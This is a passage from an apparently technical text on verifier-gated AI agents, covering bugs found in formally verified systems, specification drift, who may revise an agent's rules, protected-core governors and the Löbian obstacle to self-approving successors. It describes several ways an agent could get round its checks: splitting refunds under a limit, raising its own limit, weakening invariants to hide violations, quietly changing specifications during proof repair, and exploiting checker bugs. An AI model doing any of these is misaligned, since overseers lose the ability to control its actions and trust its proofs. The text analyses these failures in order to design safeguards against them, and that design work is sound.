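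Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs caused by CompCert's extra axioms or by the tool that turns its Rocq code into an executable program. They note that academics pay a lot of attention to these parts, and they would rather people tested the model of the assembly language against real processors.

### Verified distributed systems

A distributed system is a group of computers that work together, such as several servers that keep copies of the same data. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to program. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16:

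| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the user) | 11 | A server applied the same update twice when the network delivered a message twice |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out one request several times |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build program reported success after the prover had crashed |
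| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the eleven shim bugs could make a server crash or hang. One in Verdi let a user insert extra commands. The server separated commands by line breaks but didn't check whether the user's text contained any, so a request with a line break in it could count as two. An agent's booking tool could fail in the same way if it passed on the hotel's name unchecked. An agent with a valid proof for one booking could then hide a second booking inside the name.

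To show that the specification bug in IronFleet mattered, the researchers disabled the code that recognises repeated requests by changing only seven lines of the implementation. The system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and had a different understanding of what the specification promised.

The bug in the build program was more alarming. The program read the verifier's report only as far as the error count, which was zero, and missed a later line that reported a crash. Because IronFleet's prover came with incompatible files that made it crash, a developer could have "verified" any program, including one that asserted something false. The part that does the logical reasoning wasn't at fault.

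For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs they sampled, 12 were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Three verified prototypes are also a small sample.

In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a reply on a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other methods at the same cost. The objection is fair, and the study doesn't address it. Heiser says verifying seL4 cost no more than building high-assurance software the traditional way, but few projects have a comparable team or such a small program.

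### The lean-zip library

More recently, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress it, you get the original back.

In April 2026 the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! published *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified, then told the agent to attack what was left. The agent ran the code about 106 million times on automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs elsewhere.

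One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that figure without checking it. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program request that much memory and crash. The theorem about compressing and decompressing doesn't rule this out, because it only covers data that lean-zip compressed itself.

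The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, and it calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and could write far more data than would fit. The bug affected every version of Lean at the time.

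An agent's checker written in Lean would depend on the same runtime, even if the checker itself were proved correct. This is one reason to also run a checker like con-ron, which is compiled from a different language.

### What the failures have in common

Almost all of these bugs were at a boundary, where verified code meets a processor, a network, a file or a person's idea of what the program is for. This is partly true by definition, because if a proof is valid, a bug can violate the theorem only when an assumption fails. It is more informative that few bugs appeared elsewhere. Ordinary programs tend to fail in their optimisations and distributed protocols, but a long search of the verified ones found no bugs.

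Fonseca and colleagues explain this well. One mistake is enough to cause a failure in unverified code, but a mistake in verified code also needs a second one, in the specification or the verifier, that happens to hide it.

This argument is weaker for an agent, because it assumes that the two mistakes are accidents. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would unknowingly prove a false theorem because of a bug in Rocq. They are probably right, even though people have found about one critical bug in Rocq each year. But a hostile proposer would look for such a bug on purpose, as people did with Lean in the summer of 2026. Bugs in the proof checker are therefore a greater concern for an agent designer than for a compiler writer.

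### A list for the family's agent

The table below lists seL4's assumptions and the counterpart of each for the family's travel contract. It includes the compiler, which seL4's users no longer have to trust on some processors, and the question of whether the specification is what people want, which Heiser says proof cannot settle.

| Assumption about seL4 | Counterpart for the agent | What a designer can prove or test | What a designer has to accept |
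|---|---|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | The code that turns an approved call into a message to a bank or hotel is correct | Prove that it sends exactly the approved request; test it with lost, repeated and oversized messages | Little, if the code is short |
| The hardware follows its model | Banks, hotels and other services do only what the tool models allow | Test them with small real transactions | Their behaviour in cases nobody has tried |
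| Caches don't affect the kernel's behaviour | Stored facts, such as a room confirmation, are still valid | Prove that the Airlock doesn't rely on expired records | The hotel's promise until the record expires |
| The boot code leaves a valid state | The opening balance, permissions and passwords are right | Prove that the set-up program follows a written description | Somebody's judgment that the description is right |
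| The developers found every condition on memory | The tool models include every possible outcome | Test by looking for missing outcomes | That no outcome is missing |
| No device bypasses the processor | The agent can't act except through the Airlock | Prove this for the agent framework; try to break out of the sandbox | The operating system and hardware under the sandbox |
| The model includes every leak | Queries, the timing of calls and the wording of messages give away nothing secret | Prove this for the disclosures that the Airlock records | Leaks through anything the model leaves out |
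| The logic is consistent and Isabelle works | The logic is consistent and Lean's kernels work | Prove the kernels correct; run several of them; send them false proofs | The consistency of the logic |
| The compiler and linker work | The compiler and runtime behind the checker work | Compare the machine code with the source; build the checker with two compilers | The comparison tools, or the chance that both compilers share a fault |
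| Users want what the specification describes | The family wants what the contract describes | Prove that the clauses imply a short description of a good trip; test them on sample trips | That the description matches what the family wants |

The seven assumptions behind Proof-Carrying Contracts overlap with much of this list, but they follow the structure of a proof. This list is organized by the parts of a system because an engineer who has to test something needs to know which part to test. The coverage assumption, for example, depends on at least three rows of the table: the message code, the outside services and the list of outcomes.

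Agents differ most from seL4 in the row about outside services. A processor stays much the same after it ships, so engineers can test it once and rely on the results for years. A booking service may change its cancellation rules overnight, making last month's tests out of date. Each tool also adds its own message code and its own model, so an agent with forty tools has a far longer list of assumptions than one with four.

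Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had found, and a designer could adapt its methods. They put a program between the verified system and the network to duplicate and reorder messages, and they made disk operations fail halfway. For the Airlock, such a program could deliver the hotel's confirmation twice, or cut the connection just after the payment provider issues a card.

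Mutation tests checked the specification by breaking the code in small ways and running the verifier again. A designer could remove the step that records a payment before it is sent, and check that the proof about the budget then fails.

They also tested the verifier by making it fail on purpose. The equivalent for an agent is to stop Lean during a check, let it run out of memory, or give it a damaged file, and confirm that the Airlock refuses the call every time. This test takes an afternoon and is worth running because a checker that treats a crash as approval would undo all the other work.

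None of these methods helps with the last column, but a designer can limit how much depends on each entry there. If the family puts €2,000 in a separate bank account for the trip, a bug in Lean or a careless payment provider can't cost them more than that, as long as the bank allows no overdraft. The overdraft rule is also an assumption, but the family can check it with one phone call.

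## Changing the specification, and who may change it

Some of a designer's listed assumptions will be true when the agent starts work and false a year later. Specification drift is the growing mismatch between a fixed specification and changing circumstances or wishes. A proof kernel doesn't have this problem, because a theorem can't go out of date.

*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) contains a small example of a specification change. An AI agent had turned a human proof about typed expressions into a machine-checked one, and the researchers then happened to find a better definition of "well-typed". When they told the agent, it changed the definition and adapted the proof of a lemma that depended on it. The old lemma is still a correct theorem about the old definition.

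A rule for an agent, by contrast, can become wrong while its text, the checker and every proof stay the same. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, a method for maintaining companies' AI agents, writes that most changes to an agent's behaviour start outside the team that owns it. For example, a provider retires a model or another department revises a policy. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, therefore want every agent's specification to include rules for its own versions, retesting and rollback.

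An outdated specification often causes no error message. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a complex software project in which AI coding agents worked from written specifications. The agents relied on these completely, as a proof checker relies on its specification, so outdated specifications were the main cause of failure. Keeping the specifications current took one to two hours a week.

### What can change

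Suppose an online shop uses a verifier-gated agent for refunds. The agent may pay refunds of up to €100 on its own, and an employee decides on larger ones. Changes can affect this arrangement in three places:

| What changes | Example | Effect on the guarantee | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world that the model describes | The payment provider starts charging €2 for each refund | Valid proofs can have false conclusions | Correct the world model and redo the proofs that used it |
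| The written rule | Management lowers the daily total for refunds from €5,000 to €3,000 | Old proofs are valid only for the old rule | Prove what the new rule requires and plan the switch |
| What people want | After a wave of fraud, the owner wants an employee to look at every refund to a new customer | Proofs are valid and their conclusions true, but the protection is no longer the one people want | Rewrite the rule |

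Only a change to the written rule is visible in the system from the start. An error in the world model may show up when the bank statement doesn't match the ledger. A change in what people want doesn't show up until somebody mentions it.

Even a deliberate change to the rule can break the guarantee, which rests on an induction that starts from a state the contract permits. If the agent has refunded €4,000 by noon and management then lowers the daily limit below that amount, the shop breaks the new rule as soon as it takes effect. Management would have to start the new rule the next morning or apply it only to refunds made after noon.

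### A refund limit that nobody changes

Most of the shop's refund requests are for a coffee machine that costs €90. Then the supplier raises its prices, and the machine costs €115. The owner still wants the agent to pay routine refunds at once and an employee to review unusual ones, but a €100 limit no longer separates the two.

Suppose the shop gets 40 requests a day, 36 of them for the coffee machine, and the employee can handle 20 a day. The queue then grows by 20 requests a day, so after n days a new customer has to wait 20n/20 = n days. If the law gives the shop 14 days to pay, the shop will break the law on requests made from the fifteenth day on, even though the agent has obeyed its rule and the kernel has worked correctly.

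The agent might also find a way around the limit. If the rule applies to each refund and not to each order, the agent can pay €60 and then €55, each with a valid proof.

The queue is a sign that the limit needs attention. If the price had fallen to €30 instead, a €100 refund would be suspicious, but the agent could still pay it without asking anyone, and there would be no queue or failed proof to reveal the problem.

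### Letting the agent change the limit

Revision authority is the power to change the specification, the world model or the checker. Suppose the shop gives the agent a tool called set_limit so that the limit can keep up with prices. Before paying a €115 refund, the agent calls set_limit(150) and then proves that the refund is within the limit. The kernel checks proofs as strictly as before, but this no longer protects the shop, because the agent chooses the limit in the statement it has to prove. The protection now depends on whoever approves the calls to set_limit.

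The shop could add a fixed outer limit of €200. But a hostile agent could still raise the adjustable limit to €200, so the adjustable limit adds protection only if approval to raise it depends on something the agent doesn't control.

### Protected cores

In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, Lanotte (2026) proposes a way to approve an untrusted AI model's suggested revisions to rules that require one event to follow another within a certain time. For example, when a hospital patient's blood oxygen falls and sets off an alarm, staff must record an intervention within a set time in at least 90 percent of cases. The rule can go out of date when the patients, staffing or sensors change.

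A program called the governor decides whether a revision takes effect. The designer divides each rule into a protected core, which no revision may touch, and adaptive parts that the AI model may rewrite:

- trigger = protected trigger **or** adaptive trigger
- response = protected response **and** adaptive response

The protected trigger might be the alarms that the hospital's protocol treats as critical, and the protected response might be a documented intervention. The designer also sets the allowed ranges for time limits and minimum success rates. A revision may change one adaptive part, the numbers within those ranges, or both.

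A critical alarm still triggers the rule however the model rewrites the adaptive trigger, because the two conditions are joined by "or". A response counts only if staff documented an intervention, because that requirement is added with "and". By induction, both properties hold after any number of revisions, whoever proposes them.

But the core preserves only the wording of the requirement. It doesn't ensure that staff actually respond to critical alarms, because the 90 percent applies to all alarms taken together. If a share w of the alarms is critical, the overall success rate is

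p = w × p(critical) + (1 − w) × p(other).

If 1 percent of alarms are critical, and staff respond to all the others but none of the critical ones, the overall response rate is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, well above 90 percent. Lanotte calls this masked core failure. It can happen without a malicious proposer. In Lanotte's experiments, the proposer was a small model that looked for revisions with a good overall rate and was never shown the rate for protected cases.

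One experiment simulated a ward with 30,000 alarms, about a tenth of them critical. The model proposed extending the time limit from three steps to eight. Under that limit, staff responded in time to 95.3 percent of all alarms but only 60.8 percent of the critical ones. A governor that checked only the overall rate accepted the revision after 3,321 alarms, while one that also required 90 percent for critical alarms never accepted it.

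The shop could make the same mistake by letting the agent raise its limit as long as at least 95 percent of refunds turned out to be honest. If refunds to a card other than the one used to pay made up 1 percent of cases and were all fraudulent, but all the others were honest, the overall rate would still be 99 percent.

### What the certification requires and guarantees

Lanotte's governor accepts a revision only after a statistical test on new evidence:

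1. A detector reports that the success rate of the current rule has dropped. The governor picks one permitted proposal and fixes its wording.
2. The current rule stays in force. Meanwhile, the governor records how often staff meet the proposed rule, counting only alarms that go off after the choice. Otherwise the model could propose whatever happened to fit the past.
3. As results come in, the governor calculates a cautious lower estimate of the success rate, once for all alarms and once for critical alarms.
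4. The new rule takes effect when both estimates reach their thresholds. Alarms that went off earlier stay under the old rule, so a revision can't change the verdict on a case that is already under way.

The lower estimate after q alarms is

L = p̂ − √( ln(1/δ_q) / 2q ), where δ_q = 6δ / (π²q²).

Here p̂ is the observed success rate and δ is the risk of error the designer allows for this test. The value δ_q shrinks as q grows because the governor checks repeatedly, and each check is another chance to be misled by luck. In a simulation with a true success rate of 89.9 percent, just below the threshold, an ordinary test applied repeatedly accepted the revision in 190 of 1,000 runs, while Lanotte's test accepted it in none.

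The caution makes the test slow. With δ = 0.0125, the governor needs 928 critical alarms before the estimate reaches 90 percent, even if staff respond to every one. If 1 percent of alarms are critical, this takes about 92,800 alarms on average, or about a year in a ward with 250 alarms a day. By then, circumstances may have changed again. In another simulation, staff met the proposed rule in 92 percent of protected cases, which was enough, but the governor didn't accept the rule in any of 100 runs.

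In return, the designer can limit the probability that the governor ever accepts, over the agent's whole lifetime, a revision whose average chance of success during its test was below a threshold. If the limit is 5 percent, the designer can allot half of it to the first revision, a quarter to the next, and so on, and by the union bound the total risk stays within 5 percent. This guarantee holds for any proposer.

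It covers only the alarms in the test, though. Two hospitals could have identical records up to the day the new rule starts and very different results afterwards. To conclude anything about future alarms, the designer has to assume that conditions will stay stable, but the hospital needed a new rule because conditions had changed.

The test also measures whether people meet a rule, which doesn't show that the rule is good. If a ward is short of nurses and every response takes eight minutes instead of three, an eight-minute rule could pass the test even for critical alarms. Lanotte acknowledges that a monitor alone can't distinguish a changed situation from a real decline in safety. The remaining protection is the designer's maximum time limit, and choosing it takes medical judgment.

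### Learning from feedback what a policy means

An agent can also revise its own understanding of the written policy without changing the text. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline whose policy offers compensation to passengers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their flight. The airline meant to compensate delayed passengers whether or not they wanted to change or cancel, so an agent that follows the text turns some of them away.

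PolicyBank keeps notes on what the agent may do with each tool and under what conditions. Before launch, a trusted developer tests the agent and explains what it should have done differently. Another AI model then adds to the notes or revises them. Choi and colleagues tested this on the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench, using cases where the required behaviour differed from the written policy. They wrote 30 variations of these cases to see whether the agent had learned the general point. The table shows how often agents solved the variations, on average in one attempt and in all of four attempts:

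| Setting and model | One attempt, no notes | One attempt, PolicyBank | All four, no notes | All four, PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 74% | 0% | 48% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 72% | 9% | 40% |
| Shop, Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 83% | 0% | 55% |
| Shop, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 22% | 67% |

Results on the original tasks changed little. When people wrote the correct clarification, Gemini solved 90 percent of the airline variations, so PolicyBank closed 82 percent of the gap. The developer's explanations were essential, because when the developer only marked each attempt as right or wrong, Gemini's success rate was 31 percent and it did not solve any variation on all four attempts.

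The airline's written policy refunded insured passengers who cancelled for health or weather reasons, while the required policy also covered other unforeseen events. After feedback on this gap, the agent wrote a new note so broad that it allowed an ineligible cancellation by a passenger who had simply decided not to fly. The next round of feedback corrected the note. No money was lost because this was a test, but in live use the airline would have paid the refund. A shop whose agent adjusted its limit by trial and error would also lose money on the errors.

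The benchmark's answer key served as the required policy, and in these cases it contradicted the written policy. Benchmark designers would normally treat that as a mistake in the key. Choi and colleagues reasonably used the contradictions as stand-ins for unwritten requirements, but their results also suggest that an agent will learn a mistaken correction as readily as a good one, since it can't tell whether the policy or the feedback is wrong.

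In practice, whoever gives the feedback can therefore revise the specification. This is acceptable if that person is a trusted developer, but if customer complaints counted as feedback, a fraudster could teach the agent to pay larger refunds. Choi and colleagues leave hostile feedback to future work.

### Leaving changes to an owner

Under Song's method, each contract has a named owner in the business, and only the owner may change it. Other people and AI agents can report problems. An agent may propose a change to its own prompts or tools, together with the failures that prompted the change, the contracts it affects, test cases and a way to undo it. But it may never change the criteria it is scored on. Song gives worked examples of the method but no experiment comparing it with others.

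In the shop, the agent could report that 36 of 40 daily requests now exceed the limit. The owner could then check the price list and set a new limit of €130 per order, which would also stop the agent from splitting refunds.

This is the safest of the three arrangements, but it can still fail. The owner might take three weeks to react, and by then 336 customers would be waiting. The new limit might be wrong, and no kernel can check the owner's judgment. Somebody who steals the owner's password can change the rule without a proof. An owner who gets fifty proposals a week will probably start approving them without reading them. The owner may also see only the cases the agent reports, so the figures should come from the shop's own records.

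An owner also needs a standard for judging proposals, and *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) offers one. In the Specula system, AI agents write a formal model of a program along with invariants, properties that must hold in every state the program can reach. A model checker then looks for states that violate an invariant. A violation can mean that the program has a bug, or that the model or the invariant is wrong.

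An agent can make any violation disappear by weakening the invariant, and Cheng and colleagues warn that agents tend to take such shortcuts. Specula's agents may therefore revise an invariant only with strong evidence that it was incorrect or unnecessary, drawn from sources such as the program's code, comments or history.

The project history of the database MongoDB contains such evidence. The standard protocol for keeping copies of data consistent requires a majority of servers to have an entry in permanent storage before the system reports it as committed. MongoDB can be set to report an entry once a majority has it in memory, which is faster. The history showed that this was a deliberate choice, so Specula gave MongoDB a weaker invariant.

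By this standard, the new price list is evidence that the limit is wrong, but a month of failed proofs for €115 refunds isn't, because the limit is meant to block large refunds. Specula lets its agents judge the evidence themselves, and Cheng and colleagues found that the agents usually judge invariants correctly. But Specula also tries to reproduce each suspected bug in the real program, which exposes many mistakes. The shop has no comparable test for a refund limit, so a person should decide whether to change it.

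### What it costs to prove things again

After the owner changes the rule, somebody has to redo the proofs that depended on it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes an old objection to program verification, that there is no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original. Experience with seL4 was better than this objection predicts, but still discouraging. When the team added a feature called reply capabilities, reverifying the kernel took about a person-year, compared with about 25 for the whole original project.

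The Verisoft XT project verified software that its developers were still changing. According to *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012), the team at first applied every change to the version it was verifying, which left less time for verification.

AI agents have greatly reduced this work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used them to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system with a 6,657-line kernel. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof files. When they later applied 26 updates to the source code, the agents took a median of 35 minutes to repair the proof. The slowest repair took 12.2 hours, and in that case the specification itself had changed.

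It is less clear how much the old proofs help. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) reports a test with 12 updates, each attempted twice. Agents completed 14 of 24 attempts with the old proofs and 10 of 24 when starting from scratch. The whole difference came from one component, so the test doesn't show a general benefit.

Changing a rule can be difficult even when nobody has to prove anything. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) had AI agents turn written specifications into tests and then refine another agent's instructions until it passed them. This worked in 11 of 12 runs with the original specifications but in only 7 of 12 after Rehan revised them. An agent that handled expense claims passed its tests in all three original runs, but in only one of three after Rehan revised its rule to send amounts above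 a spending cap to a manager. Successful revisions kept 97 percent of the old behaviour that was supposed to stay the same. Some revisions failed because the AI-written tests for the new rules contradicted each other.

A designer can prepare for the most likely changes. If the shop proves its refund lemma for every limit L, not only for €100, the owner can change the limit without a new proof, though adding a manager's approval would still need one. Small modules also help. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, recommends components with simple specifications that engineers can verify separately. In an agent built this way, a change to the payment provider's fees wouldn't affect the proofs about email.

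An AI agent that redoes proofs could also change the specification unnoticed. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex helped finish proofs about a garbage collector, the part of a running program that frees unused memory. Some tempting shortcuts would have changed what the proofs were supposed to establish. A repair to the meaning of a specification would also have looked like routine maintenance to anyone reading only the commit history. The shop should therefore keep its rules in a file that the agent repairing the proofs can't edit, as Comparator does with its challenge file, and send the owner every proposed change to that file.

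## Approving a new version of the agent or its checker

An agent's software changes as well as its rules. Companies release new AI models every few months, and Lean's developers corrected their kernel several times in the summer of 2026. Anyone who relies on a verifier-gated agent therefore has to decide repeatedly whether a new version of the agent or its checker may replace the old one.

The current version could decide this itself by accepting a successor only with a proof that the successor is safe. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began studying such agents in the early 2010s. They say an agent tiles if it is willing to create successors of the same design, the way one tile repeats across a floor.

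The problem Fallenstein and Soares describe with this plan comes from logic itself. The plan looks promising because a successor is source code, and they expect a self-improving AI to use formal logic whenever it needs very high confidence in a property of that code.

### What the agent has to prove

Suppose the greenhouse agent could replace itself with a new version that has a better thermometer and a cleverer suggester. Its fallback for tonight, leaving the vent open, is worth 0.69. To install the new version, it has to prove that doing so is worth at least as much. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, splits this into four conditions that the agent must be able to prove:

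- **Design.** The successor takes either its own fallback action or an action with a valid proof.
- **Fallback.** The successor's fallback is at least as good as the current agent's.
- **Soundness.** Whatever the successor's checker accepts as proved is true.
- **Installation.** The installation puts exactly this program in control.

Soares later relaxes the installation condition, since a rewrite can fail. The agent may then count the possible failure as one more outcome, as long as the total still comes out ahead. Suppose the new fallback closes the vent when the thermometer reads cold and opens it otherwise:

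| What happens after the installation | Probability | Value if the successor uses its fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The installation fails and the vent motor stops | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The thermometer reads cold | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| The thermometer reads mild | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The total is 0.02 + 0.34 + 0.45 = 0.81, so a successor that only used its fallback would beat 0.69. The agent can prove this by arithmetic, and it can prove the design condition by inspecting the successor's code.

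But the successor will also act on its suggester's ideas. If it only accepts proofs of true statements, every suggestion it follows is at least as good as its fallback, and installing it is worth at least 0.81. People use the same argument to decide that a suggester-verifier agent is worth building, but the agent can't use it to approve a successor that reasons in the same theory.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

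Let T be the theory in which both versions write their proofs, and let □A mean that the statement A has a proof in T. For the soundness condition, T has to prove the following for every statement A that the successor might rely on:

□A → A

In words, if A has a proof, then A is true. When A is "0 = 1", the formula means that if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 equals 1. Since 0 doesn't equal 1, this is equivalent to saying that 0 = 1 has no proof, or that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory can prove its own consistency if it includes ordinary arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. So if T proved its own soundness, T would be inconsistent and would prove every statement.

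Löb's theorem (1955) is more precise. If T proves □A → A for some particular A, then T already proves A. The argument uses the self-referential sentence S, "If S has a proof, then A is true."

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then T proves "If S has a proof, then A is true". T also proves that S has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can describe. So T proves A.
2. T can carry out step 1 itself, so T proves that if S has a proof, then A has one too.
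3. By assumption, T proves that if A has a proof, then A is true. So T proves that if S has a proof, then A is true.
4. This is what S says, so T has now proved S.
5. Since S has a proof, step 3 gives A.

These steps work for any statement A. In the earlier greenhouse example, a hostile suggester that wanted the vent open needed a proof that 0.69 is at least 0.83. No such proof existed, but one would if the agent could assume that everything it proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares note that, in general, such an agent could prove that its new fallback is the worst possible policy.

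The agent therefore can't use the soundness condition, so it can't approve a successor of its own design, even one that only fixes a spelling mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

### Proof assistants that work for the agent

The obstacle matters much less when the successor only proposes. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may perform an action once it has verified a statement A. The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory. If the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine knows only that A has a proof, and by Löb's theorem it can't infer A from that. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed.

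Weaver calls this paradoxical, but a verifier-gated agent works this way by design. The Airlock always checks the proof itself, so a family can swap one AI model for a much cleverer one.

Weaver suggests the same arrangement for self-modification, with the second agent allowed "only to think, not to act". In a machine that rewrites its own code, this could mean protecting certain parts of the code from change. The obstacle returns when the successor gets its own checker and acts without sending its proofs back.

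### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares use a simple example to show why it is dangerous to treat the obstacle as a technicality and let the agent trust its successors anyway.

An agent wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same source code. It reasons, "If I don't press the button now, then at the next step I will either press it or have found a proof that it will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so I don't have to press it now." The agent does nothing, and because the same reasoning applies at every later step, nobody ever presses the button.

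Each version relies on the next one to have a good reason, and the next one's reason is that it relies on the version after that. The paradox doesn't depend on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares mention a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that used probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the Löbian obstacle and ran into almost the same paradox.

An agent that uses ordinary set theory does press the button. It can't prove that its future self will do the right thing, so it can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing, and it takes its fallback action of pressing. Here the Löbian obstacle keeps the agent from delaying forever. A solution has to let the agent approve good successors without also allowing that delay.

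A deadline removes the informal version of the paradox, because on the last day there is no later self to rely on. The family's travel contract has a 30-day deadline, but many useful tasks, such as keeping backups up to date, have none.

### Using a different theory for each version

Since an agent can't prove its own theory sound, it could give its successor a weaker one. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of theories that starts with T₀, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ is T₁ plus the corresponding axiom for T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way.

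Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory, though the limit of seven is only an example. An agent that rewrites itself once a minute could start in T₅,₂₅₆,₀₀₀ and continue for ten years. All the theories in the sequence are consistent if a certain very large infinite set exists, which set theorists commonly assume. Even with a high limit, however, the agent can never approve an unlimited line of successors, and each version reasons in a slightly weaker theory than the one before.

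Fallenstein found a sequence that never runs out. Each theory in it proves only true statements, and each can show that the next one is right about statements of one particular form:

For every ℓ, ψ(ℓ) holds,

where a program can work out, for any given ℓ, whether ψ(ℓ) is true. "Up to time ℓ, the AI has not destroyed the world" could be such a ψ. If a statement of this form is false, somebody can find out at a definite moment. "The button will get pressed eventually" doesn't have this form, because at any given time the agent may still be about to press it.

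Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to goals by giving later rewards less weight. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point per step, and a reward counts fully in the first step, half in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. Suppose also that pressing the button now is worth 0.75. A successor that puts off pressing and earns nothing in the first two steps can earn at most 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 0.5 after that. So if the agent claimed that its successor would do at least as well as pressing now, the claim is provably false after two steps.

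The restriction to such statements matters little for a verifier-gated agent, because most safety clauses have the right form, including "The family never commits more than €2,000." An agent could use this sequence to approve successors indefinitely, provided that it only needs to be sure of such clauses and that each successor uses the next theory in the sequence.

### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine shows what happens without such a sequence. It may rewrite even its own proof checker if it can prove that the change is worthwhile. Fallenstein and Soares describe the machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to become another agent of the same kind, usually an identical copy.

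Such a machine runs into the obstacle twice. It can't prove that a proposed successor with the same theory is sound, and it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might one day find a faulty proof that happened to approve the best possible policy. The machine can't show that this won't happen, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

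The greenhouse agent avoids the second problem because its fallback is a plain program that opens or closes a vent. A human-written fallback such as the Airlock's control routine also avoids it, because a person can work out what the routine will do without deciding whether a logic is consistent.

### Changing what permits an action

Weaver changes what permits the agent to act. He adds a predicate to the theory, "A is assertible", which roughly means that A has a perfect justification. The extended theory can prove that all its theorems are assertible. It doesn't contain the rule that whatever is assertible is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't lead to a contradiction. The agent's designers then add a rule outside the theory that if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible".

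The designers' rule supplies the trust that the logic couldn't, so the machine with the assistant can now act on the report that A has a proof. Weaver also proves that if the original theory is sound, the extended theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic, or even that a false statement is assertible.

Giving a successor general permission to act on its own is much harder. For this, Weaver introduces an endless sequence of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each 1 larger than the next. Ordinary whole numbers can't form such a sequence, because they would eventually reach zero, but the theory is still consistent because no finite part of the sequence leads to a contradiction. The first agent must prove that its action makes success assertible to degree κ₁, its successor must do the same to degree κ₂, and so on. Each agent's standard is then just strict enough for its predecessor to approve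 it.

Weaver admits that this device is strange and doubts that the problem as posed has an ordinary solution. The conditions also don't seem to rule out a chain in which each agent does nothing but activate the next, which would be the procrastination paradox again.

The same idea appears more recently in *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025), which gets a basic form of tiling by having the agent prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly.

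### Löb-safe logics

Another approach is to look for the step in Löb's argument that an agent could do without. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies this to the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe knowledge and belief. Löb's theorem holds for belief if four things are true:

- The agent can consider sentences that refer to themselves.
- If it believes A and believes that A implies B, it believes B.
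- It believes every theorem of the logic.
- If it believes A, it also believes that it believes A.

The most common logic of belief meets the last three conditions and also requires that an agent never believe a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that this logic is inconsistent for an agent that can think about self-referential sentences. The standard logics of knowledge fail in a similar way.

Ahrenbach drops the last condition and proposes two logics in which Löb's theorem doesn't hold. In one of them, an agent believes something only if, as far as it can tell, it might know it. That logic suits people, who are often unsure what they believe.

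It doesn't help an agent whose beliefs are theorems that a kernel has checked. If such an agent has a proof of A, it can always prove that the proof exists by describing how the kernel checks each line. People use a kernel because it lets them recheck proofs, but this ability also brings the Löbian obstacle.

### Agents that weigh probabilities

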